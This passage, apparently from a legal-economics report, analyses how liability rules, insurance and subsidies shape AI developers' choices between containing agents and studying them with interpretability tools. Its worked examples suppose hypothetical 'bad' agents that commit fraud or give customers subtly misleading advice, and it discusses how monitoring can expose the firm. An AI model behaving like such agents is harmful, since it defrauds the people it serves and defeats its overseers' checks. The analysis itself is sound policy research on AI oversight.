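As Ramakrishnan explains, the largest danger to the developer is punitive damages, because the report shows that the developer knew of the risk. The developer could cite the same report as proof of its diligence, but it can't be sure that a jury would agree.

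Ramakrishnan thinks the problem may be worse for AI than for cars or chemicals, where regulators can require testing or disclosure. That contrast has limits, since California and New York now require frontier developers to adopt protocols against some catastrophic risks. These protocols still leave developers much freedom over how closely to study their models.

The last row of the table takes the danger to an extreme. The developer is strictly liable, and courts triple the damages for any harm whose risk it had measured. After a study, a contained bad agent would earn 100 − 30 − 180 = −110, so the developer withdraws it. A good agent earns 100 − 30 = 70 when unrestricted and 67 when contained. Expected profit is therefore

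0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 70 = 63,

slightly less than the 63.1 the developer earns by containing its agent without a study. It would refuse the study even if it were free. The study would be worth $17.9 million to society, counting the loss from withdrawing a bad agent that the developer should have contained. This developer spends $30 million on containment and nothing on understanding, when the best plan includes the study and an average of only $3 million on containment. That is the bias in question, under a rule that is still formally strict.

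But the result requires courts to punish developers for knowing about a risk even when they responded sensibly. If courts tripled damages only when the developer released an agent it knew to be bad, the study would still be worth $17.9 million to the developer. Between these extremes, let q be the chance that a jury punishes a developer after a good agent causes a disaster. The study's value in millions of dollars is then

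17.9 − 18q.

A developer would refuse a $10 million study once q passed about 44%. Punitive damages therefore discourage understanding mainly when developers expect juries to confuse measuring a risk with ignoring it.

### Ignorance as a defence

Requiring victims to prove causation gives companies a different reason not to investigate their products' risks. In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997), the law professor Wendy Wagner argues that tort law had led chemical makers to leave their products untested. A person who develops cancer decades after exposure must produce scientific evidence that the chemical can cause it. The manufacturer is usually best placed to do that research, and if it doesn't, probably nobody else will, which leaves the victim without a case.

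Wagner calls this "immunity for ignorance" and pairs it with a "penalty for knowledge". Some courts excuse a manufacturer whose testing matched the best science of its day, but not every state allows this defence, and plaintiffs often choose where to sue. A manufacturer whose testing falls slightly short also loses the defence, and its own adverse findings become evidence against it. Wagner reports that no toxicity research was available for more than 80% of chemicals in commerce, and lists the liability rules as one cause. The figure alone doesn't show how much of the gap the rules explain, since testing is expensive and customers may not pay for it.

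In a footnote, Wagner criticises Shavell's 1992 result for assuming that victims have sources of evidence other than the manufacturer's research. This criticism directly challenges the case for strict liability, because a strictly liable manufacturer pays only if the victim can prove causation. If victims have no other evidence, the research creates liability that would otherwise not exist, and the value of the information to the manufacturer differs from its value to society.

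How far the argument applies to AI depends on the harm. Wagner makes exceptions for injuries that appear immediately and diseases distinctive enough to trace to a particular product. Theft by phishing becomes apparent fairly quickly, and investigators might trace it without the developer's research. Gradual damage to the mental health of a chatbot's users would be more like cancer from a common chemical, because many things can cause it and victims would need studies of large groups to show that the chatbot did.

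When an agent commits a crime, activity logs would often be better evidence of causation than anything researchers found inside the model. A log of sent emails can show that the agent defrauded a particular person, which a feature labelled "strategic manipulation" can't do. A developer that wanted to make causation hard to prove would therefore keep fewer logs, which would also weaken its containment.

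In an example from Ramakrishnan, the developer gives up containment altogether. If it offers its model only through its own servers, its records may show who used the model in a cyberattack. If it publishes the weights, victims may be unable to show which model the attacker used, so the more dangerous form of release can carry less liability. Under negligence, a jury may find the release itself careless, which gives the developer a reason not to publish the weights. Strict liability removes that reason because it doesn't depend on carelessness.

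*When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner, 2022) proposes changing the liability rules so that companies must investigate possible widespread harms they have chosen not to study. This change resembles the duty to study under complete negligence and would give a developer a reason to investigate even if it expected the findings to help its victims.

### Monitoring that exposes the firm

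The law professor Jennifer Arlen found a similar conflict in corporate crime, in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994). A company that is strictly liable for its employees' crimes has a reason to monitor them, because employees who expect to be caught commit fewer crimes. But monitoring also makes the authorities more likely to learn of the crimes that still happen, and the company is fined for each one they discover.

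In a hypothetical case, employees commit 100 crimes a year and the authorities discover 10% of them, so the company pays 10 fines. Monitoring reduces the crimes to 60, but its records help the authorities discover 30% of those, so the company pays 18 fines. The company is better off not monitoring, even though monitoring prevents 40 crimes. Raising the fine gives it more reason not to monitor, because each of the eight extra fines is larger. Reducing the fine for companies that monitor and report would help.

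A developer that monitors its agents' internal states during use faces the same trade-off if its alerts reveal frauds that victims would never have traced. The trade-off is weaker for research done before release. If a study leads the developer to fix a bad agent, there will be fewer crimes to discover, and a general finding about the model may provide little evidence of who was harmed.

### What remains under strict liability

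Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove that the harm was foreseeable, so the developer no longer risks having its report used to prove this. But it still fears punitive damages and having its research used to prove causation. Ramakrishnan therefore calls strict liability a partial cure at most, and adds that evidence of blame may lead juries to award more for pain and suffering. Legislatures could abolish punitive damages, but Ramakrishnan warns that compensatory damages alone can leave companies with too little reason to take care.

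Ramakrishnan also argues that strict liability may make developers more afraid that a victim will prove causation. A victim who proves causation can still lose a negligence case if the developer was careful, but under strict liability that proof may decide the case. Evidence of causation therefore helps the victim more and hurts the developer more.

Strict liability does give developers one small encouragement to commission studies. Victims who can win without proving fault have less reason to search the developer's files, so an embarrassing report is less likely to come out. The possibility of punitive damages weakens this encouragement, because it gives victims' lawyers a reason to keep searching. Supporters of negligence count the reduced searching as a defect of strict liability, since such searches inform the public and regulators about dangerous products.

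### The development-risk defence

The development-risk defence in European product liability law protects developers only while a defect is undiscoverable, which gives them another reason to prefer that nobody can detect a fault. The defence is available in Germany, according to Legal 500's *Germany Product Liability*.

Suppose the defence covered the disasters in the example and no existing method could detect a bad agent. The developer would pay only for a good agent's mistakes, an expected $9 million (0.9 × $10 million), so it would run its agent unrestricted and earn $91 million. If someone then published a perfect and free method for detecting bad agents, the developer would lose the defence, use the method and earn $82 million. The developer would be $9 million worse off, but the agent's expected value to society would rise from $31 million to $82 million.

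The developer therefore has a reason to hope the science stays undeveloped. It also gains nothing by developing the method itself. If a court ignores unpublished techniques, the developer keeps the defence whatever it finds and can run a bad agent unrestricted, so the study is worth nothing to it. If a court counts the developer's own findings, the study costs it the same $9 million. The defence also gives this developer too little reason to contain its agent, so it weakens both precautions instead of favouring containment.

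The incentive is probably weaker in practice than these figures suggest. One developer can't stop universities, research institutes or rivals from publishing, and several developers already publish interpretability methods. The defence is also narrow, because a court might decide that ordinary testing could have revealed a tendency to commit fraud, even if nobody could have found it by examining the model's internals. The incentive is most likely to affect publication decisions, since a developer that keeps a technique secret may preserve the defence for itself and the rest of the industry.

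People discover some risks only by using a product. Goeschl and Pfrommer argue that strict liability can slow this learning. In their two-period model, potential users of a new technology differ in how much they would gain from it. If enough of them use it in the first period, everyone learns whether it is dangerous, but strict liability may deter too many of them.

They find that a well-designed negligence rule does better than strict liability when the stakes are large but the technology would not be worth using on existing knowledge alone. The negligence rule requires enough care to deter users who would gain little, while letting the others go ahead. After the first period there is nothing more to learn, and strict liability becomes the better rule. The argument is relevant to agents because early versions of Mythos Preview caused problems that Anthropic's automated tests had failed to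 simulate. However, victims are harmed when lessons are learned this way, and a good interpretability tool would be valuable because it could provide some of those lessons before release.

### Presumptions that reward an explanation

The new EU directive also gives developers a reason to understand their systems, because they may need to rebut its presumptions of defect and causation. This partly reverses the problem Wagner describes. A developer that has done no research may have nothing damaging to disclose, but it may also lack the evidence to rebut the presumptions.

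Suppose the developer expects $20 million in claims for losses its agent did not cause, and has to pay them all because it can't explain the agent's behaviour. If a study let it defeat half of these claims, the study would be worth another $10 million to the developer. Most of that gain would come from claimants, so it would not make the study more valuable to society. It could still offset some of the reasons developers have to avoid research.

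A developer can rebut a presumption without interpretability. In a dispute about causation, it can use its logs to show that the agent never contacted the claimant. In a dispute about a defect, evidence from the model's internals could help explain why the agent acted as it did, but a court may find a large set of ordinary safety tests easier to follow. The presumptions encourage developers to be able to explain their systems but do not require the explanation to come from inside the model.

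### Whether courts can credit understanding

The negligence rule under which understanding is worth $27 million depends on a court accepting that a developer had good grounds for lifting its restrictions. In a 2025 article, Weil doubts that courts will look so closely and expects them to ask whether a company used "well-established alignment techniques and safety practices". A permission limit could become an established practice fairly easily, but a new method for reading a model's internals could not, at least until many companies had adopted it. As Goeschl and Pfrommer note, Parchomovsky and Stein argued in 2008 that judging negligence by custom discourages innovation.

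If established practice includes containment, this is the rule in the table under which the study is worth $18 million, slightly less than the $18.9 million it is worth under strict liability. If established practice doesn't include containment, a developer could run its agent unrestricted, owe nothing and earn 100 whatever a study found, so the study would be worth nothing to it. Weil's argument for strict liability is strongest in this second case.

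In a later manuscript, Weil argued that negligence cannot reach failures that current science can neither predict nor prevent, because a court has no precaution to name. Ramakrishnan replied in 2026 that releasing the model can itself be careless, and that juries receive broad instructions about reasonable conduct. Ramakrishnan also found no case over a model's dangerous behaviour in which an AI developer defended itself by calling the behaviour impossible to predict or prevent. Developers instead said they had taken reasonable precautions.

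One example is the suit by the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after ChatGPT allegedly encouraged him. The family alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly and the model had passed. Both sides therefore treated what OpenAI knew before release as important. These are the parties' claims, not a court's findings, and they concern tests of the model's behaviour.

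Ramakrishnan defends negligence but adds a new doctrine for cases in which a model does something closely analogous to a serious crime or intentional tort, as the phishing agent did. Victims could reach a jury without further proof of carelessness, and a court might even require the developer to prove that it had been careful. That stronger version would reward a developer that could explain its agent, much as the European presumptions do. Ramakrishnan accepts that the doctrine would bring negligence closer to strict liability.

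Ramakrishnan claims that negligence also has an advantage within the company, because a general counsel can tell executives that exceeding best practice on testing and safeguards will offer some protection in court. Under strict liability the counsel can't make that argument, but could still point out that fewer accidents mean fewer damages. The legal protection argument matters most when damages would exceed everything the company owns, because the prospect of paying them in full then no longer deters it.

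Some scholars worry that AI is too opaque for courts to judge negligence. Ramakrishnan responds that courts can examine a company's policies, release decisions and accident rates without understanding the inside of a model, just as they judge human error without neuroscience. This is a good defence of negligence, but it leaves interpretability a minor role. If courts can decide cases from this kind of evidence, they will mostly credit developers for work that shows up in it.

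Victims may also find it hard to hold a developer liable for failing to do an interpretability study, because they would have to show that the study would probably have prevented their loss. In the AuditBench experiment, interpretability tools raised average success to 46.9% on the models where they helped most. If that were the chance of finding a real fault, victims relying on that figure would narrowly fail the usual "more likely than not" test, even if the developer would certainly have repaired the fault. Courts sometimes relax this requirement. For example, when a company fails to warn of a danger, many courts presume that the victim would have heeded the warning. A similar presumption about safety research would give developers a much stronger reason to do it.

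Full credit from courts may not be necessary. Suppose containment is the usual standard, but there is a chance k that a court accepts a developer's evidence that its agent was good. The value of a perfect study, in millions of dollars, is

18 + 9k.

Under negligence, the developer's gain from studying its agent equals the social value of $18.9 million when k is just 10%. When k is higher, negligence gives the developer more reason to study its agent than the social value justifies.

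A court has a harder task when the tool is imperfect. The earlier tool catches 80% of bad agents and wrongly flags 10% of good ones. With containment at $30 million, a developer is right to lift the restrictions on an agent that passes. But bad agents cause disasters so much more often than good ones that they would still account for about 60% of the disasters among agents that pass. A jury that thought the study had reached the wrong answer would usually be correct. It would then have to decide that relying on the study had still been reasonable, even though the victims had lost $10 billion.

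## Why understanding can be worth more to society than to the developer

In the baseline, a perfect study is worth $18.9 million to the developer and the same amount to society. This assumes that the developer bears all the harm and keeps all the benefit. If other people bear some of the harm or receive some of the benefit, the developer may refuse a study that is worth more to society than it costs.

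Endres and Friehe's research on strictly liable polluters also covers the choice between an end-of-pipe device, such as a chimney filter, and a cleaner production process. A filter resembles containment, and a cleaner process resembles a repair based on understanding. The polluter again chooses much as a social planner would, but a cleaner process may also help other factories.

### Research that other firms can use

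Suppose three developers each have a business agent like the one in the example. One of them could invent a perfect method for telling good agents from bad ones, which the other two could then copy for free. The method would be worth $56.7 million to society (3 × $18.9 million) but only $18.9 million to the developer that invented it. If the research cost $25 million, no developer would do it, and society would miss a net gain of $31.7 million.

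Without the method, the three developers spend $90 million containing all their agents. With it, they would spend $25 million on research and an average of $9 million on containment. They therefore spend too much on containment and too little on understanding. This bias toward containment arises under ordinary strict liability, even though every developer can pay for the harm it causes and the courts make no mistakes.

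Research that costs less than $18.9 million can also stall. If it costs $15 million, a developer that was sure nobody else would do it would gain $3.9 million by doing it. But the developer would gain $18.9 million if a rival did it first, so all three developers may wait.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that AI safety research is especially prone to this problem. The results of this research are mostly ideas and software, which spread to other firms more easily than machinery does. Much of the cost is also upfront and doesn't depend on how many products use the results. Competition makes such research less attractive because each firm has fewer sales to spread the cost over. A single company that owned all three agents would pay the $25 million because it would receive the full $56.7 million.

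The argument applies best to exploratory research. Trout notes that developers have already invested heavily in refining established training techniques, but many experts doubt that refinements will be enough for more capable systems. In a survey Trout cites, 70% of machine-learning experts thought safety research should have a higher priority. The result suggests that safety research as a whole gets too little investment, but it doesn't show that the shortfall is larger for interpretability than for containment.

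A developer could charge its two rivals for the method. If each paid $12 million, the developer's total gain would be $42.9 million, and it would do the research. A specialist company could also make a profit by selling the method to all three. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, doubts that this would work for alignment tools, because competitors can easily copy or reverse-engineer a tool after its release. Selling studies of individual agents may be easier, since each customer needs its own.

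A stronger objection is that firms share containment tools too, as Anthropic did with its sandbox code. Suppose a $15 million project would cut the cost of containment from $30 million to $20 million for each of the three developers. It would be worth $30 million to society but only $10 million to the firm that paid for it, so no firm would fund it either. Trout expects pooled funding to help research on controlling untrustworthy agents, on testing for dangerous capabilities, and "possibly" on interpretability.

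Spillovers therefore discourage both kinds of research and leave developers to rely on existing tools. A developer keeps most of the benefit of configuring a sandbox for its own agent, or of studying that agent with an existing interpretability tool. The bias towards containment arises because sandboxes already work fairly well, while interpretability still needs a good deal of research before a developer could rely on it to lift restrictions. If interpretability tools matured, this reason for the bias would weaken.

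Preventing accidents can itself benefit rivals. Trout points out that after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the whole American nuclear industry faced a public and regulatory backlash. A disaster at one AI developer could similarly lose the others customers. That is a reason to expect developers to do too little prevention, whether by containment or by understanding.

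### Paying for shared research

A $6.1 million grant would let the inventor just break even on the $25 million project, but the government would have to know the cost of the research to set that amount. It could instead offer a grant equal to the other developers' benefit, $37.8 million. The inventor would then gain $56.7 million before research costs, and would do the research whenever it cost less than it was worth to society. This larger grant costs taxpayers more, and the government still has to estimate the benefit to the other firms.

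Endres, Friehe and Rundshagen (2014), in *It's All in the Mix!*, work out the ideal subsidy for two polluting firms. Each firm chooses how much to pollute and how much research to do. Firm i's level of technology is

Tᵢ = rᵢ + αrⱼ,

where rᵢ is its own research, rⱼ is the other firm's research, and α is the fraction of that research that spills over. Under strict liability, each firm pollutes the right amount for the technology it has. But it does too little research, because it ignores the other firm's gain. A subsidy for each unit of research, equal to α times what an extra unit of technology is worth to the other firm, leads both firms to choose the best levels of research and pollution.

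On this analysis, spillovers are a reason to add a research subsidy to strict liability rather than abandon it. The subsidy is harder to set if the government can't tell which firm does research more cheaply. The low-cost firm should get the larger subsidy, because its research helps a firm with worse technology, which has more to gain. In the paper's numerical example, one firm pays 100,000 for each unit of research, the other pays 200,000, and 1% of research spills over. The ideal subsidies are about 1,990 a unit for the low-cost firm and 980 for the high-cost firm, so a single rate would be wrong for at least one of them.

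Endres and colleagues find that a "double negligence" rule can solve this problem under certain conditions. A firm escapes liability only if it keeps pollution below a limit and reaches a required level of technology. In the same example, the government sets both requirements at the best levels for the low-cost firm and offers everyone the smaller subsidy. The low-cost firm earns more by meeting the requirements, and the high-cost firm earns more by missing them and paying damages, so both do the right amount of research.

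For AI, such a rule would excuse a developer only if it contained its agent well enough and met a standard for interpretability. A court would struggle to set that standard until researchers agree on how good interpretability tools are. Endres and colleagues acknowledge that strict liability may do better if policymakers set the requirements much too high or too low.

They also assume that the firms don't compete for customers, so neither minds helping the other. AI developers do compete, and one that invents a method may keep it secret even if a subsidy paid for the work. A government that wants spillovers would have to make publication a condition of the subsidy.

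Developers could also share the cost. Split three ways, the $25 million project would cost each developer about $8.3 million, for a net gain of $10.6 million each. But if one developer stayed out, the other two would still gain by paying $12.5 million each, and the one that stayed out could copy the result for free. Joint research could therefore easily break down unless members can keep the results to themselves or the law makes everyone contribute. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, suggests that compulsory insurance through a jointly owned insurer could make everyone contribute, though such an insurer would be unlikely to fund speculative new ways of building AI that had no bearing on its members' existing products.

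### Benefits that go to users

So far, this report has treated the developer's $100 million in revenue as the full value of the agent's work. Users usually gain something beyond what they pay. Suppose that over the year this extra gain is $40 million from an unrestricted agent, $15 million from a contained one, and nothing if the developer withdraws the agent. The table adds this gain to the developer's profit, in millions of dollars.

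| | Unrestricted | Contained | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad agent | −500 + 40 = −460 | 10 + 15 = 25 | 0 |
| Good agent | 90 + 40 = 130 | 69 + 15 = 84 | 0 |

Without a study, containing the agent is still best for society, with an expected value of 63.1 + 15 = 78.1. With a perfect study, the expected value is

0.1 × 25 + 0.9 × 130 = 119.5.

The study is therefore worth $41.4 million to society but still only $18.9 million to the developer, which gets none of the users' extra gain. If the study cost $25 million, the developer would skip it and keep its agent contained. In nine cases out of ten, that agent would be a good one that society would want released.

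This gap makes imperfect tools much more valuable to society. The earlier tool, which catches 80% of bad agents and wrongly flags 10% of good ones, is worth $6.8 million to the developer. It is worth about $27.6 million to society, because 83% of agents pass and users gain another $25 million from each agent the developer then frees. The developer would ignore a tool that caught only 58% of bad agents and raised no false alarms, but society would gain about $21 million if the developer acted on it.

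Even without a study, the developer may also restrict its agent when society would be better off if it didn't. If containment cost $50 million, the developer would still contain its agent, because its expected profit would be $43.1 million instead of $31 million. Including the value to users, the contained agent would be worth $58.1 million and the unrestricted one $71 million. Ramakrishnan described this excessive caution with the example of medicine doses.

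These figures include the users' gain as new value, which may exaggerate the problem. If customers could switch to a rival's equally good agent, they would lose little when this developer restricted its own. The developer might also capture more of the gain by charging large customers more. If it captured the whole gain, the study would be worth $41.4 million to the developer as well.

A developer that doesn't receive users' gains can also choose a cheaper form of containment over one that is better for society. Suppose a more selective sandbox prevented just as much harm, cost the developer an extra $5 million, and raised users' gains from $15 million to $35 million. Society would gain $15 million, but the developer would lose $5 million, so it would keep the cruder sandbox.

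A $6.1 million subsidy would be enough to get the developer to buy a perfect $25 million study, but a research subsidy won't get it to act on the 58% tool's results. Paying it $25 million for every agent it runs unrestricted would, because the payment would replace the users' missing contribution. But paying developers to remove restrictions is dangerous when some of them can't pay for a disaster. A developer with few assets might take the money and skip the study.

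### Developers that cannot pay in full

Return to the original example, without extra gains for users, but suppose the developer has only $2 billion to lose. After a $10 billion disaster, it pays $2 billion and its victims bear the rest. Its expected payments are therefore a fifth of the expected harm. Without a study, its expected profits in millions of dollars are:

- unrestricted: 100 − 13.8 = 86.2
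- contained: 100 − 30 − 1.4 = 68.6

The developer drops containment altogether. If a study showed that the agent was bad, it would contain it and earn 100 − 30 − 12 = 58. If the agent was good, it would run it unrestricted and earn 98. Its expected profit with the study is

0.1 × 58 + 0.9 × 98 = 94,

so the study is worth $7.8 million to it. Society would gain $51 million, because the study would stop the developer from running a bad agent without restrictions.

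If the study cost $10 million, the developer would spend nothing on either precaution. The best plan for society would be to buy the study and contain the agent only if it was bad, at an average cost of $3 million. The developer would therefore spend too little on both understanding and containment, so limited assets don't by themselves cause a bias towards containment.

The effect depends on how much the developer has to lose. The last column gives the study's value to society if the developer makes the best use of it.

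| Amount the developer can lose ($bn) | Choice without a study | Value to the developer ($m) | Value to society ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Contain | 18.9 | 18.9 |
| 5 | Contain | 23 | 18.9 |
| 4 | Run unrestricted | 18.6 | 51 |
| 2 | Run unrestricted | 7.8 | 51 |
| 0.5 | Run unrestricted | 0 | 51 |

With $5 billion to lose, the developer overvalues the study slightly, because it pays only half of the extra harm from freeing a good agent. Below about $4.8 billion, it stops containing agents it hasn't studied. With $500 million to lose, it wouldn't contain even an agent it knew was bad, so knowing would make no difference to it.

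These amounts are small for a leading AI company, but the share of the damage a company can pay depends on its size relative to the disaster. A company with $200 billion to lose would also pay a fifth of the damage from a $1 trillion disaster. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion and warns that someone could use AI to spread a worse virus.

Trout discusses two reasons why a firm with limited assets might take more care than this example suggests. One is that money spent on care is partly free to such a firm, because after a disaster that money would have gone to its victims anyway. But an unstudied, unrestricted agent has only a 0.69% chance of causing a disaster, so this discount on $30 million of containment is worth at most about $200,000. Trout reports Shavell's point that the effect matters less when accidents are unlikely.

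The owners may also want to keep the company in business. If a developer with $2 billion in assets also expects future profits worth $3 billion, its owners have $5 billion to lose in a bankruptcy. They will then contain the agent and value a study at $23 million. But Trout argues that many young AI firms worry more about running out of money or falling behind competitors than about a rare lawsuit. A firm that expects to fail unless it sells enough this year has little reason to protect later profits.

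Limited assets also affect which kind of containment a developer chooses. Suppose one restriction reduced the damage from each disaster from $10 billion to $1 billion without making disasters less likely, and another cut the probability of a disaster by 90%. Both would prevent the same expected harm, but a developer with $2 billion would save only $6.9 million in expected payments from the first, compared with $12.4 million from the second. The developer therefore has especially little reason to limit how much damage its agent could do.

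A government could bar developers from releasing such an agent unless they held enough assets to pay for a disaster. That would keep out some developers whose agents are worth having. Trout adds that the requirement could push firms already short of money closer to bankruptcy. Compulsory insurance would let developers pay for the risk gradually through premiums.

### Punitive damages for smaller harms

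A developer that can't pay for a catastrophe may still be able to pay for smaller accidents that show one is possible. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes punitive damages that would impose liability in advance for catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. The forum post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* explains that courts would award these damages for smaller harms correlated with such a catastrophe.

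To see how this might work, take the developer with $2 billion again. It leaves $8 billion of each disaster unpaid. An unrestricted bad agent causes a disaster with probability 6%, so its unpaid expected harm is $480 million. For a good agent, the figure is $8 million. Suppose a bad agent also has a 60% chance of committing a smaller fraud during the year, and a good agent has a 1% chance. A court could then add $800 million in punitive damages to every smaller fraud. The expected punitive damages would be

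- bad agent: 0.6 × 800 = 480
- good agent: 0.01 × 800 = 8.

These amounts equal the unpaid harm, and the developer can pay $800 million. If containment prevents 90% of both smaller frauds and disasters, the developer makes the same choices as in the baseline and again values the study at $18.9 million. This calculation leaves out the harm from the smaller frauds and the chance that one developer has to pay for both a fraud and a disaster.

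The remedy can reward superficial containment over understanding if the developer finds a way to prevent only the smaller frauds. Suppose a $10 million filter blocks 90% of these frauds but no disasters. A developer that hasn't studied its agent would install the filter, drop the other restrictions and expect to earn $70.7 million, compared with $63.1 million from containing the agent properly. Expected harm from disasters would stay at $69 million. The developer would pay at most $14.6 million for a perfect study, though society would gain about $60 million from it.

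In a reply to a commenter on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil acknowledges that companies might eliminate the warning incidents without doing much about the catastrophic risk. Weil therefore wants damages to depend heavily on how much reducing the smaller harm also reduces the larger risk. Under that formula, the filter would earn the developer little credit. But since a filtered bad agent would commit a smaller fraud only 6% of the time, the developer would have to pay $8 billion per fraud, four times what it has, to make up for the unpaid harm.

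A court would also have to judge whether a small fraud and a possible disaster had the same cause. Interpretability could help, for example by showing whether the pattern behind the small fraud also appears when researchers test the agent on larger ones. A developer with such evidence might be able to show that an incident was harmless, so the proposal could make understanding more valuable. But it would discourage understanding if courts awarded the damages only for known risks.

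In a post for LawAI, a legal research institute, Weil accepts that liability has trouble with catastrophic risks that are unlikely to produce smaller incidents first. Weil has not abandoned the proposal, which was part of the framework for a February 2026 talk at Harvard Law School.

### Making other developers pay the rest

Friedman proposes that if a developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay the damages in full, the other frontier developers would pay the remainder. A formula would set each one's share according to its riskiness, using measures such as computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. Friedman modelled this "shared residual liability" on the state funds that cover an insolvent insurer's obligations by charging other insurers.

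Suppose five equal developers each have $2 billion to lose. If one causes a $10 billion disaster, each of the five pays $2 billion. The victims receive full compensation, but the developer that caused the disaster loses no more than before, so a study of its own agent is still worth only $7.8 million to it.

The other four now have a reason to want that study. An unrestricted agent costs them a combined $55.2 million in expectation. If a study led its developer to contain it only when it was bad, that cost would fall to $12 million. The study is therefore worth $43.2 million to the other four and $7.8 million to the agent's developer. The total, $51 million, is its full value to society. The five could agree to pay for it together.

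Friedman expects such agreements to include developing and sharing alignment tools. A developer would have a reason to give a useful tool to a rival, because the developer would pay part of the damages if the rival's agent caused a disaster. Sharing damages could reduce the spillover problem. Friedman thinks a genuine safety agreement would probably survive antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors, but suggests writing an exemption into the statute to remove doubt.

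Pressure from rivals could still favour containment. If the developer contained every agent, the other four would save $49.7 million, which is $6.5 million more than they would save with the study. They would pay for fewer disasters, and they wouldn't bear the $30 million cost of the restrictions. They can also check a sandbox more easily than an interpretability study, and might welcome restrictions on a competitor's product. They would probably ask for containment unless they had to share the cost of whatever they demanded.

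Friedman's formula for dividing the bill has a similar weakness. It is meant to reward developers for becoming less risky, but it uses computing power, model size and revenue, which measure how large a developer is. A developer that studied its agents carefully would pay the same share as an equally large one that didn't. Adding a measure of interpretability would help only if someone could verify it.

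Sharing the cost of damages can also make a developer less careful, if it expects others to pay for its mistakes. Friedman's main answer is that the others would pay nothing until the responsible developer had run out of money. Having them pay earlier might keep a company whose safety work was valuable in business, or stop its assets from going to a less careful owner, but it would also weaken the company's incentives. If the others started paying once the developer had paid $1 billion, a study would be worth only $2.4 million to it, compared with $7.8 million when it has to pay the full $2 billion. Friedman suggests treating some of the money as a loan that the responsible developer would have to repay.

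### Research that pays off late

A new interpretability method may take several years to develop. Suppose the method would be worth $18.9 million in five years' time. A developer whose investors demand a return of 20% a year would value it today at

18.9 ÷ 1.2⁵ = 7.6 million dollars.

If society needed a return of only 3% a year, the value would be $16.3 million. The developer would refuse to spend $10 million on the research now, though society would gain from it. The sandbox's costs and savings come in the same year, so the developer's impatience hardly affects that choice. Delay, like spillovers, can therefore bias the developer toward containment under strict liability, even if it can pay damages in full.

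Part of the developer's 20% may cover the chance that the research fails or that new models make the method useless, rather than impatience. Society bears those risks too, so if they accounted for most of the difference, the developer would be right to refuse. The same impatience would also discourage long-term research on sandboxes. Trout notes that discounting matters less when accidents are frequent, because safety research then brings benefits sooner. Discounting matters most for rare disasters, and those are the ones for which a developer might most want to understand its agent.

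Studying an agent can also delay its release, while containment may let a developer release it at once. Weil warns in the same LawAI post that one lab's progress could lead others to move faster and take less care, and thinks it would be neither fair nor practical to hold the first lab liable for the results. A developer choosing between releasing a contained agent now and studying it first will therefore ignore how its haste affects its rivals, except where their reaction reduces its own sales.

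Long delays can also make harm impossible to trace, which can weaken the developer's reason for taking either precaution, just as limited assets do.

Untraced harm has a different effect if containment can't prevent it. Suppose a bad agent also gives customers subtly misleading advice that costs them $100 million in total, and nobody ever connects the losses to the agent. Restrictions don't stop the advice because it goes through a channel the agent needs for its work. A contained bad agent still earns its developer $10 million, but it now costs society a net $90 million, so if a study finds that an agent is bad, withdrawing the agent is best for society. If the developer would do that, the study is worth $27.9 million to society. But the developer would pay at most $18.9 million for the study, and would keep running the bad agent with restrictions.

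### When one firm trains the model and another uses it

The company that trains a model often sells access to other businesses, which build it into their own products. These deployers can restrict what an agent does for their customers, but they usually can't study the model's internals, because the provider keeps the weights. If only deployers are liable, the firms that pay for accidents can contain the agent but usually can't do the research needed to understand the model.

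The provider still gains something from making the model safer, since deployers will pay more for it. Suppose a perfect study would be worth $18.9 million to one deployer, and the provider can capture half of that through higher fees. The provider would gain $9.45 million, so it would refuse a study that cost $10 million. With three such deployers, it would gain about $28.4 million and would pay even for the $25 million method. A provider that sells to many businesses can therefore overcome part of the spillover problem by collecting fees from everyone who benefits.

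*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model. The provider decides how much to invest in safety before it bargains over fees with each deployer, and the deployers then add their own safety work. The provider's investment helps every deployer, so it invests more when there are more of them, sometimes enough that they do no safety work themselves. But it may still invest less than would be best for the industry. The deployers would gain by jointly paying it to do more, but bargaining separately over fees doesn't produce that payment.

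The model's main version makes only deployers pay for accidents. An extension makes the provider liable as well, which has two opposing effects. Let a be the part of a deployer's unit costs that safety work can't reduce, b the part it can reduce, and w the provider's cost of running the model. Let aₚ and bₚ be the provider's new liability costs, divided in the same way. Safety investment rises or falls with

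(1 − a − aₚ − w)(b + bₚ).

Liability for avoidable accidents raises the second factor, because safety work also saves the provider money. Liability for unavoidable accidents lowers the first factor, because it makes the business less profitable and so reduces the return on making it safer.

In an invented example where a + w is 0.4 and b is 0.02, the product is 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.012. If provider liability adds 0.01 of avoidable cost and 0.05 of unavoidable cost, the product rises to 0.0165 and investment increases. If it adds only 0.001 of avoidable cost but 0.1 of unavoidable cost, the product falls to 0.0105 and investment decreases. Strict liability for harm that nobody knows how to prevent could therefore reduce spending on safety. The model doesn't include research that would make such harm preventable, which is one of the main things interpretability could offer.

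It also matters whether the law creates new liability or only divides existing liability differently. In the model, if the law moves part of the deployers' liability to the provider, the provider raises its fees to cover the cost, and total safety investment and everyone's profits stay the same. If the model is right, suing the developer instead of the deployer would change little unless victims recovered more in total.

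That prediction depends on the provider and each deployer being able to bargain over the deployer's safety work as well as the fee. A contract can fairly easily require a deployer to cap outgoing emails or have a person approve payments. It's harder for a deployer to demand that the provider understand its model, because the deployer couldn't check whether the provider did. If the two sides can agree only on precautions they can both verify, their contracts are likely to favour containment.

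The model treats all safety spending as a single kind of investment, such as collecting more data for safety training, so it doesn't allow a direct comparison of containment and interpretability. It also leaves out catastrophic risks, so it is a better guide to routine harms, such as bad advice to customers, than to a $10 billion fraud. Its analysis of subsidies is still useful here. When deployers do no safety work of their own, a small subsidy to them may achieve nothing, while a subsidy to the provider increases total investment. For interpretability, that would mean subsidising the firm that holds the weights, or researchers with access to them.

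## How insurance changes the choice

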